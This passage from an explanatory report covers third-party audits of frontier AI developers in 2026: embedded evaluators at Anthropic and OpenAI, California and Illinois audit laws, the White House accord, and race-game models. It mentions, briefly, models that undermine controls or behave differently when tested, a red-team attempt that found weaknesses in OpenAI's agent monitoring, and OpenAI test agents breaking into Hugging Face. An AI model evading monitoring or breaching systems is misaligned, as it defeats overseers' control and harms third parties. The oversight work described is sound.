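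Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, roughly what Brundage and colleagues expected a whole AAL-1 audit to cost. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced decisions they made while drafting and editing. An evaluator that takes no fee can still have some of the same incentive as the auditors in Gujarat if it needs the company's permission to come back.

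### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Six days was short even by AAL-1 standards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access and information.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Both companies described the evaluators' access as similar to an employee's.

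The right to publish was harder to agree on. According to a Reuters report, carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both companies at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Their fear has some basis. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

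Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. A month later, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, which are the most detailed of the four.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
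| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Conversations with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Only staff OpenAI has approved, unless OpenAI is told |
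| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Apollo can publish its conclusions and explain its limits, but OpenAI can restrict the supporting evidence |

Under its terms with Apollo Research, OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it was unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's task as finding out whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, in tests and when OpenAI's own staff use them. Models can behave differently when they are being tested.

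The other three assessors have different tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will carry out two assessments, one looking for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed and the other examining whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect such behaviour. It can choose what to investigate in the first, but the scope of the second was still under discussion in November. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

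Critics think this falls short of an employee's access. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself described METR's work as narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

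OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, says assessors can see material including source code, training data and unfinished models if their work requires it. It also says the assessments support OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord that six companies signed in September.

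The audit terms a developer accepts are some evidence of whether it is trustworthy. Suppose a developer would lose 100 units of value from a damaging report, and evaluators with full access and freedom to publish would have a 5% chance of finding something damaging at a trustworthy developer and a 60% chance at an untrustworthy one. The expected loss from letting them in is then 5 units for the trustworthy developer and 60 for the untrustworthy one. If a reputation for openness is worth 40 units, only the trustworthy developer agrees. But if developers can suppress four out of five damaging findings, the expected losses fall to 1 and 12, so both agree and their agreement no longer distinguishes them.

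By this reasoning, Anthropic's decision to give up its veto is a stronger signal than an agreement that lets the developer choose what evaluators see. It isn't conclusive, because both companies were under public and political pressure after the summer's incidents. An untrustworthy developer might have accepted the same terms to avoid the suspicion a refusal would cause.

Terms for outside evaluators also vary within a single company. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A customer who reads that outside experts have evaluated Claude needs to know the tier to judge how much that means.

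The new arrangements resemble AAL-2 in their access to internal material, and Apollo's is also similar in duration. Their scope is narrower than AAL-2's, at least at OpenAI, where the assessors study how models behave and how well the company tests and monitors them. Readers will learn little from any of the four about how well OpenAI protects its model weights from theft.

### Too few evaluators

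The same few people do much of this work. Besides placing six staff at Anthropic, METR published two reviews of parts of Anthropic's latest risk report between 20 October and 5 November. In the same period, it published the results of a three-week attempt with Redwood Research to defeat OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. The attempt revealed several new weaknesses.

Qualified people are probably harder to find for audits than money. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That would pay for about 70 AAL-2 audits at $1 million each, although METR also has to fund its research from it. Many experts on frontier AI, however, hold shares in the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues would bar people from leading an audit of a company whose shares they hold, but would let them contribute if they disclose their holdings. According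 to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, which rules out, for example, owning its shares or taking its funding.

A shortage of evaluators also weakens any pressure that reputation puts on them to stay honest. Few others could take METR's place if it lost access to a major developer after a critical report, and relying parties would have few other evaluators to compare it with if it became too lenient.

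### Why staff have to be free to speak

On 1 October 2026, between Altman's promise and the first agreements, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three researchers who had worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, including in work involving an outside evaluator, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

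The three disputed this and alleged that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that he had never shared the company's intellectual property, and that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI denied the allegations and said it remained committed to outside evaluators. Six weeks later it named METR as one of its assessors.

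Both accounts involve contact with an outside evaluator, but they differ on whether the researchers broke legitimate rules. An outsider can't settle that without knowing what the researchers shared. The effect on their colleagues could be similar either way. The three warned of a chilling effect, and an employee who isn't sure which conversations are allowed may avoid them all.

Auditors need to talk to employees to learn whether a company carried out the plans recorded in its documents. Suppose five employees know that a developer skipped an important safety check. If each has an independent 30% chance of telling the auditor, the auditor has an 83% chance of hearing about it. If fear of dismissal lowers each employee's chance of telling to 5%, the auditor's chance of hearing falls to 23%.

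The auditor also learns less from silence when staff are afraid to speak. If half of all developers skip the check, silence from staff who feel free to speak raises the probability that a developer did the check from 0.5 to 0.86, while silence from frightened staff raises it only to 0.56. This also hurts honest developers whose staff are afraid, because their employees' silence no longer counts for much in their favour.

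Developers have reasons to control these conversations, since an employee could give away trade secrets that have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic addresses this by telling staff that they may share almost everything with METR and naming the exceptions. At OpenAI, if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform the company before having a substantive conversation. Assessors can ask to speak with additional employees and can ask OpenAI to confirm things they have learned informally. But an employee who wants to report that a manager hid something would have to accept that OpenAI will know about the conversation. The day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private.

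## Laws and accords that attach consequences to an audit

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to give evaluators access, and other developers are free to refuse it. A government can require audits, or leave them voluntary and reward developers that pass. In 2026, California, Illinois and the White House each gave outside audits a formal role, but only Illinois made them compulsory.

### Licensed private regulators

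California's approach resembles *regulatory markets*, an idea that Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described in 2023. In such a market, the government sets the outcomes AI developers must achieve, such as a maximum risk of serious accidents, and licenses private bodies to verify that they do. These bodies compete for developers' business, but one that lets its clients miss the government's targets can lose its licence. Bova and colleagues' model of thorough and careless regulators describes a similar market, except that the government pays the regulators.

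Fathom, a nonprofit headed by Andrew Freedman, promotes a similar scheme and calls the private bodies *independent verification organisations* (IVOs). The policy analyst Keller Scholl explains in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that developers would join voluntarily and get partial protection from liability in return. He adds that Hadfield and Clark would let private regulators impose meaningful penalties, while Fathom's verifiers could only refuse to certify a developer, and would lose the developer's fees by doing so.

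In such a market, the government doesn't have to keep up with testing methods, and verifiers have a reason to invent better ones. But the government still has to find out whether a verifier's clients are safe. Suppose it accepts a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of a serious accident per developer, and one lax verifier has ten clients that each have a 1 in 100 risk. There is a 90% chance that none of the ten has an accident in a given year, so if the government judged verifiers by accidents, this one would probably keep its licence for several years. The government could judge verifiers by their clients' test results instead, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

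### Who may verify in California

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 sets rules for anyone who audits whether a company's controls meet state law. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate some auditors as IVOs. The table draws on the enacted texts in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

| | Registered auditor (AB 1405) | Designated IVO (SB 813) |
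|---|---|---|
| Start | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| How to qualify | Supply information and pay a yearly fee | Demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks |
| What the auditor discloses | The standards it applies and the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate | Yearly report to the state on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding |
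| How it loses its status | Removal for breaking the rules | Suspension or termination, for example for misrepresentation or conflicts of interest |

Registration doesn't show that an auditor is good, and the agency must publish a statement that it doesn't endorse the auditors it lists. But the register could help buyers compare auditors, as Alalawi and colleagues recommended. The basis an auditor gives for its accuracy claims is the closest thing in either law to a published false pass rate, although auditors may redact trade secrets.

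Both laws let a developer pay its auditor. SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result, and an IVO must be free from the developer's control. AB 1405 bars auditors from:

- having any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count by itself;
- auditing systems or controls they designed, built or operated for the developer;
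- assigning someone who held a job with the developer in the previous 12 months involving material responsibility for what is now under audit;
- letting anyone working on the audit look for a job with the developer before it ends.

Earlier drafts of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit, but the enacted law has no such waiting period. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer can therefore apply as soon as the audit ends, and so still has a reason to please it.

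AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the developer a report covering the audit's scope and results, any deficiencies, and whether the developer followed its own safety rules. The report must also list anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in the auditor's access. Those details would help a hospital avoid reading too much into a favourable report, but the developer doesn't have to show the report to anyone, so a developer that fails can hire another auditor and publish only a favourable result.

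AB 1405 doesn't require the state to repeat any audits. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency may then investigate. The bill also protects an auditor's employees if they report violations, which matters because they may be the only outsiders who have seen the evidence. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own rules on reports and independence, and the state accountancy board investigates them.

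### What a verified developer gains

The first version of SB 813 offered developers of certified AI a "rebuttable presumption", according to the bill summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If someone sued over an injury or damaged property, the court would have assumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. People who sue for negligence usually have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption's value would have depended on how much evidence a court required to overcome it.

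The enacted law contains no such presumption and doesn't protect audited developers from liability. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that a developer was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The developer could cite the audit as evidence of care. But the injured person might be able to use the audit report too, for example to argue that the developer ignored a deficiency the auditor had told it to fix.

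Protection from liability would have given developers a stronger reason to seek certification, but untrustworthy developers would have gained the most from it. Suppose applying for a certificate costs 40, a certificate brings in 100 of extra business, and 90% of trustworthy and 30% of untrustworthy developers pass. An untrustworthy developer expects to gain only 30 from applying, so it doesn't. If the certificate also saves a trustworthy developer 5 in expected damages and an untrustworthy one 60, the untrustworthy developer's expected gain rises to 0.3 × 160, or 48, and it applies. A fee above 48 would keep it out. A presumption that injured people can rebut would have a smaller effect than full immunity, because the evidence against careless developers is usually stronger.

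Legislators removed a second possible benefit. An earlier draft, described in a California Assembly analysis, covered audits against an "advanced safety standard", which a developer could have used to show that it did more than the law required. According to BSA, a software industry group, amendments on 24 August removed a planned AI safety commission and the provisions directing the state to develop such standards. The amendments also specified that no developer has to undergo an audit. BSA welcomed the changes but still considered a state system for IVOs premature.

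A verified developer in California therefore gets a report, some evidence it can use in court, and any advantage the audit gives it with customers or insurers. The law doesn't promise it lighter regulation or the state's endorsement.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). These developers must hire an independent auditor every year. According to a fact sheet from Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the auditor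 must have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be public within 30 days.

The audit checks whether a developer follows its own *frontier AI framework*, which legislation from the Illinois General Assembly requires large developers to write, publish and comply with. A developer with modest commitments could therefore pass more easily than one with ambitious ones, which gives a developer that wants an easy audit a reason to promise less. Readers have to compare the frameworks as well as the audit results.

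Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest developer covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue. Brundage and colleagues expected an AAL-2 audit to cost at least that much, so the threat of a fine alone gives developers little reason to pay for a thorough audit. Breaking the law could also damage a developer's reputation, so one that cares only about cost would probably still buy an audit, but the cheapest one the attorney general will accept.

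### What the decision to apply reveals

A developer's decision to apply for a voluntary audit can be evidence of whether it is trustworthy, but when every developer has to undergo an audit, only the result can distinguish them. The table compares a compulsory audit with two voluntary schemes for 100 trustworthy and 100 untrustworthy developers, with the same pass rates of 90% and 30% respectively. In the first voluntary scheme, the fee deters every untrustworthy developer. In the second, a fifth of each group applies, for reasons unrelated to trustworthiness.

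| Scheme | Trustworthy developers with a pass | Probability of trustworthiness with a pass | Probability without a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, fee deters untrustworthy developers | 90 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Voluntary, a fifth of each type applies | 18 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Compulsory | 90 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

Making the first voluntary scheme compulsory would make a pass less informative, because untrustworthy developers would also take the audit and some would pass. The hospital, with its threshold of 0.8, would stop relying on a pass. Making the second scheme compulsory wouldn't change what a pass means, but many more trustworthy developers would have one, so lacking one would become strong evidence of a problem.

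Illinois can't rely on the audit fee to keep out untrustworthy developers, so its audits have to be accurate. California's voluntary audits could be convincing with less accuracy, but only if untrustworthy developers don't find them worth buying.

Even when audits are compulsory, developers can still reveal something about themselves voluntarily. They might choose an auditor known to be strict, pay for a higher assurance level than the law requires, or publish the full report. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue could also volunteer for an audit that Illinois requires only of larger developers.

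### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main commitments. Each company promises internal controls to monitor its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and a committee of independent board members to receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

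The AI Responsibility Accord is voluntary and creates no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called this approach "self-policing". The accord allows for its steps to become law later.

| | California's laws | Illinois' SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | No | Yes, large frontier developers, every year | The six signatories promise one |
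| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who has to see the results? | The developer | The public, in redacted form | A committee of the developer's board |
| Penalty for having no audit | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |

A customer can't learn much about the six companies from their signatures. All of them signed, and signing required little of them, so an untrustworthy company had no reason to refuse (a pooling outcome). The companies may differ more in how they keep the promise, but the accord doesn't commit them to publishing any audit findings.

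The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Avani Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the accord's wording supports her criticism. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to develop standards.

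One of Desai's examples is an auditor that helped design the controls it examines. AB 1405 will forbid this for audits of compliance with California law, but an auditor with this conflict could still satisfy the accord.

### Can verifiers keep politics and leniency out?

Freedman argues that IVOs could "insulate the facts" from politics by separating factual questions from political ones. Elected governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, and independent experts would determine whether a developer stays within that limit. Scholl doubts this would work, pointing out that vaccines are still a political issue despite good evidence that they are safe.

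ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* identifies Fathom as the sponsor of SB 813. The enacted law doesn't achieve the separation Freedman describes. It sets no acceptable level of risk, and applicants to become IVOs propose their own benchmarks and methods, so verifiers will partly decide what counts as safe enough. The agency can also suspend an IVO for conduct that casts doubt on its objectivity or competence. It needs that power to remove bad verifiers, but a government that disliked an IVO's findings might misuse it. The law offers some protection by requiring the agency to publish its criteria.

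Scholl mainly objects that verifiers who compete for developers' business will do the minimum the government requires and otherwise offer speed and low cost. His example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash, whose penalties came too late and were too small to change their behaviour. He adds that some AI buyers may prefer a lenient verifier because they won't bear all the harm if something goes wrong.

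California's ban on result-dependent fees doesn't answer this objection, because the auditor still wants the developer's next contract. The threat of losing its registration might deter it from being lenient, but only if someone notices the leniency. If leniency is worth 10 to the auditor, as in the earlier example, and complaints expose it only one time in 50, the penalty has to exceed 500. A large firm might lose that much if it could no longer audit, but a small firm set up to sell easy passes would not.

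SB 813 also weakens the objection by keeping audits voluntary and not requiring courts to accept them as proof of care. Investors bought rated bonds partly because regulations relied on ratings, but in California a pass that nobody believes is worth little. Scholl's objection applies more strongly to Illinois, where large developers need an audit whether or not anyone believes it. The published reports are a partial safeguard, because outsiders can compare what different auditors examined and found.

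Scholl also argues that assigning verifiers at random, one remedy for shopping, would remove the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. But the Gujarat reform combined random assignment with higher pay for more accurate auditors. Verifiers could also compete on accuracy if someone repeated enough of their tests to measure it.

Legal requirements may also make audits either more or less thorough. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, argues that strong requirements can stop companies from testing just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Both could be right, since a requirement could improve the worst audits but also give some developers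 a reason to do only the minimum when they would otherwise have done more.

### Decisions still to come

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on two questions that the September laws leave open: whether to require evaluators inside companies that develop the most powerful AI, and whether to set standards for an adequate audit. Requiring evaluators could make what Anthropic and OpenAI now do by agreement compulsory in California, and audit standards could limit how far auditors can compete by doing less work.

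Who should pay evaluators is also unsettled. Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they have to be careful if they want developers to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pool money in a shared fund for evaluators, so that developers don't pay them directly. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A shared fund would do little to ease evaluators' fear of losing access if each developer could still choose whom to admit.

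According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Virginia has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would require testing. A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

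## Whether rival developers hold back when they know each other's type

A developer's rivals can read its audit results too. If they learn that it is careful, they may feel able to take more time or see a chance to overtake it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play an idealised AI race for money.

### A race between two companies

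Two players, each in the role of a technology company, chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever got furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Players also earned points in each round:

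| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player is safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player is unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe development carried no penalty until the race was over. The winner, or both players after a tie, could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The loser faced no such risk. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had been unsafe in half of the rounds would have a 30% chance of losing everything.

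Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. After each round, they saw their rival's choice, earnings, accumulated risk and position. They learned nothing about how the rival had behaved before the race, and all groups had the same amount of information about their rivals. The experiment therefore shows how people react to a rival's moves, but not to verified information about the rival's type.

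From the second round on, players chose unsafely in 64% of rounds when the maximum risk was 10%, and in 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more safe choices at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Players' willingness to gamble, measured before the race, didn't predict their choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han have only thin evidence for their conclusion that fear of falling behind drives unsafe development. It comes from analyses they had not planned in advance. In the analysis that best supports the conclusion, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26% when both players had just chosen safely (p = 0.048). The effect of position was not significant in the other three analyses that included it, and in two of those, players who were ahead chose unsafely more often, if anything.

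The rival's last move was a better predictor of whether a player would make an unsafe move. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were 2.4 times as high after the rival had made an unsafe move as after a safe one. In the planned analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the association was weaker and just short of significance (p = 0.057).

### Why a label saying "always safe" invites exploitation

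A self-interested developer that knows its rival's type can use the payoffs to work out how to respond. Suppose first that each developer is either always safe or always unsafe, and let p be the maximum risk of a setback. Over nine rounds, two safe developers earn 50 + 9 = 59 each. Two unsafe developers each earn 50 + 18 = 68 if they avoid a setback, or 68(1 − p) on average. An unsafe developer always beats a safe one, earning 100 + 21.6 = 121.6 if it avoids a setback, or 121.6(1 − p) on average, while the safe developer earns 5.4.

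| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When p is above about 13%, two developers do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe. But until p reaches about 51%, a developer that is unsafe against a safe rival earns more than the 59 it would earn if both were safe. Between these two values, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if a label identifies one of them as always safe, the other learns that it can exploit that developer. Above 51%, this simple version becomes an assurance game, and the same label would give a rival a reason to be safe too.

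However, a subtler rival can exploit an always-safe developer at any level of risk. If it is unsafe in the first round and safe from then on, it stays half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. This strategy earns about 102 on average when the maximum risk is 60% and 97 when it is 90%, compared with 59 from mutual safety. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore find that always being safe is never an equilibrium once developers can use such strategies.

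A developer is harder to exploit if its rival knows that it will respond to unsafe development by developing unsafely too. Fernández Domingos and Han model this with developers that start safe and then copy the rival's last move. Two such developers can remain safe when the maximum risk is 90%, but not when it is 60%. At 60%, if a rival started with an unsafe move and then copied, the two would take turns being unsafe. The rival would be half a step ahead whenever the race ended after an odd number of rounds, and would earn about 62 on average instead of 59.

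Even at 90%, copying doesn't deter a developer from switching to unsafe development late, a strategy the model leaves out. A developer that is safe for four rounds and unsafe from the fifth would earn about 64 on average against a rival that copies, because the rival responds one round late and never makes up the half step. To protect a careful developer, a label would have to show that the developer will respond to unsafe development by others soon enough to take away their advantage. An audit of its safety practices doesn't normally cover that.

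### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. The share was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5's choices depended almost entirely on the level of risk, and were nearly always unsafe when the risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

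The models also differed in how they reacted to a rival. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, but it hardly helped to predict GPT-5-nano's choices. If developers let AI agents make such decisions, two agents with equally good safety records could respond very differently to an unsafe rival.

Pham and colleagues told models that the executive they represented had a low or high appetite for risk. Changing the instructions from the lowest to the highest appetite raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A label for an agent like this would therefore have to cover its instructions as well as the model.

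It is unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside this comparison. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but got only 17% of the expected payoffs right. Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory.

### When trust is enough

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would be a *trust dilemma*, another name for the assurance game. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as people who favour racing assume, then racing could provoke a war, produce a system nobody can control, or give whoever controls it too much power at home. Each state should therefore prefer not to build it, as long as the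 other doesn't either.

How sure each side has to be depends on four payoffs. Let R be what a developer gets if both hold back, T if only it races, P if both race, and S if only it holds back. If the rival holds back with probability q, and R is greater than T, holding back is the better choice when

q ≥ (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

In an example by Katzke and Futerman, R is 10, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0. The required probability is then 1/9, or 11%, which supports their claim that verification could be far from perfect and still work. But in another of their examples, a state believes that building superintelligence has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that its rival will build it, which would be just as bad. The state therefore builds it, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that its rival would too. So whether a weak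 label is enough depends on how bad winning the race would be, which the two sides may judge differently.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield discuss what makes AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. The factors they list correspond to the terms in the formula:

- Developers trust each other to cooperate (a higher q).
- Mutual cooperation is worth more to them (a higher R).
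- A developer loses less if it cooperates alone (a higher S).
- A developer gains less by exploiting others' cooperation (a lower T).
- Developers do worse if nobody cooperates (a lower P).

A label mainly affects the first factor, but the others determine how much trust is necessary. In one version of the race experiment, developers must choose between always being safe and always being unsafe. When the maximum risk is 60%, safety is the better choice if the rival is at least 68% likely to be safe. When it is 90%, a 3% likelihood is enough, because T and P are much lower. When it is 10%, even certainty that the rival will be safe isn't enough, because T is greater than R. Making unsafe development more expensive, for example through liability, could therefore lead developers to hold back in response to a rival's label they would otherwise ignore.

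### Capability and conduct

Learning how *capable* a rival is can have the opposite effect from learning that it is trustworthy. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed this with a model in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In a simplified version, two developers have capabilities that are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each chooses a level of precautions, also between 0 and 1, and its performance is its capability minus its precautions. The better performer wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its precautions. Each developer regards losing as no better than a disaster.

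If neither developer knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose precautions of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the weaker developer would give up all precautions for a chance to win, so the stronger one can take precautions only up to the size of its lead. That lead averages 1/3, so the average risk is 67%.

Publishing developers' capabilities would lower the risk if it revealed a wide gap between them. A developer with a lead of 0.8 can take precautions of 0.8, which cuts the risk to 20%. But the lead exceeds 0.5 in only a quarter of cases. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also find that information can raise or lower the risk, because rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart and more when they learn they are close.

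Information is less dangerous if the better performer doesn't always win. Suppose capabilities differ by at most 0.5, and a developer's probability of winning is 0.5 plus its advantage in performance. Without information, both developers again choose precautions of 0.5. If both know that one is 0.4 ahead, the leader chooses 0.63 and its rival 0.37. The more careful developer then wins 63% of the time, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 46%.

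An auditor could avoid the problem by reporting whether a developer keeps its safety commitments without revealing how capable its models are. Katzke and Futerman, citing the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, describe a similar difficulty in arms control, where inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying but not so much that they threaten its security.

### How quickly rivals can detect a sprint

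If developers have promised to limit how fast their models improve, though, an auditor has to track capability to know whether they keep the promise. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model how quickly rivals need this information. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. *Pacing* means advancing no faster than safety research. Each firm releases its model after a fixed delay, and its progress stays hidden until then.

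A firm that breaks away can build a lead during this delay, before its rival starts to race in response, so a longer delay makes breaking away more tempting. Suppose that racing raises a firm's profits at a rate of 20% a year and lowers its rival's at 10% a year. Firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm. If the risk is constant whenever a released model is ahead of safety research, the formulas give the following limits.

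| Yearly rate of disaster when ahead of safety research | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing can't last at any delay |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

Better information therefore matters only between 5% and 10% in this example. Below 5%, firms that care only about profit would race even if they could see everything their rivals did. Both firms racing also remains an equilibrium at every delay, so letting firms see each other's progress makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

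Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay. The evaluators would have to tell rivals something about how advanced unreleased models were, which developers may regard as a trade secret. Fudenberg and Koh's model also assumes that a system poses no risk before its release, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

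### What competition law allows

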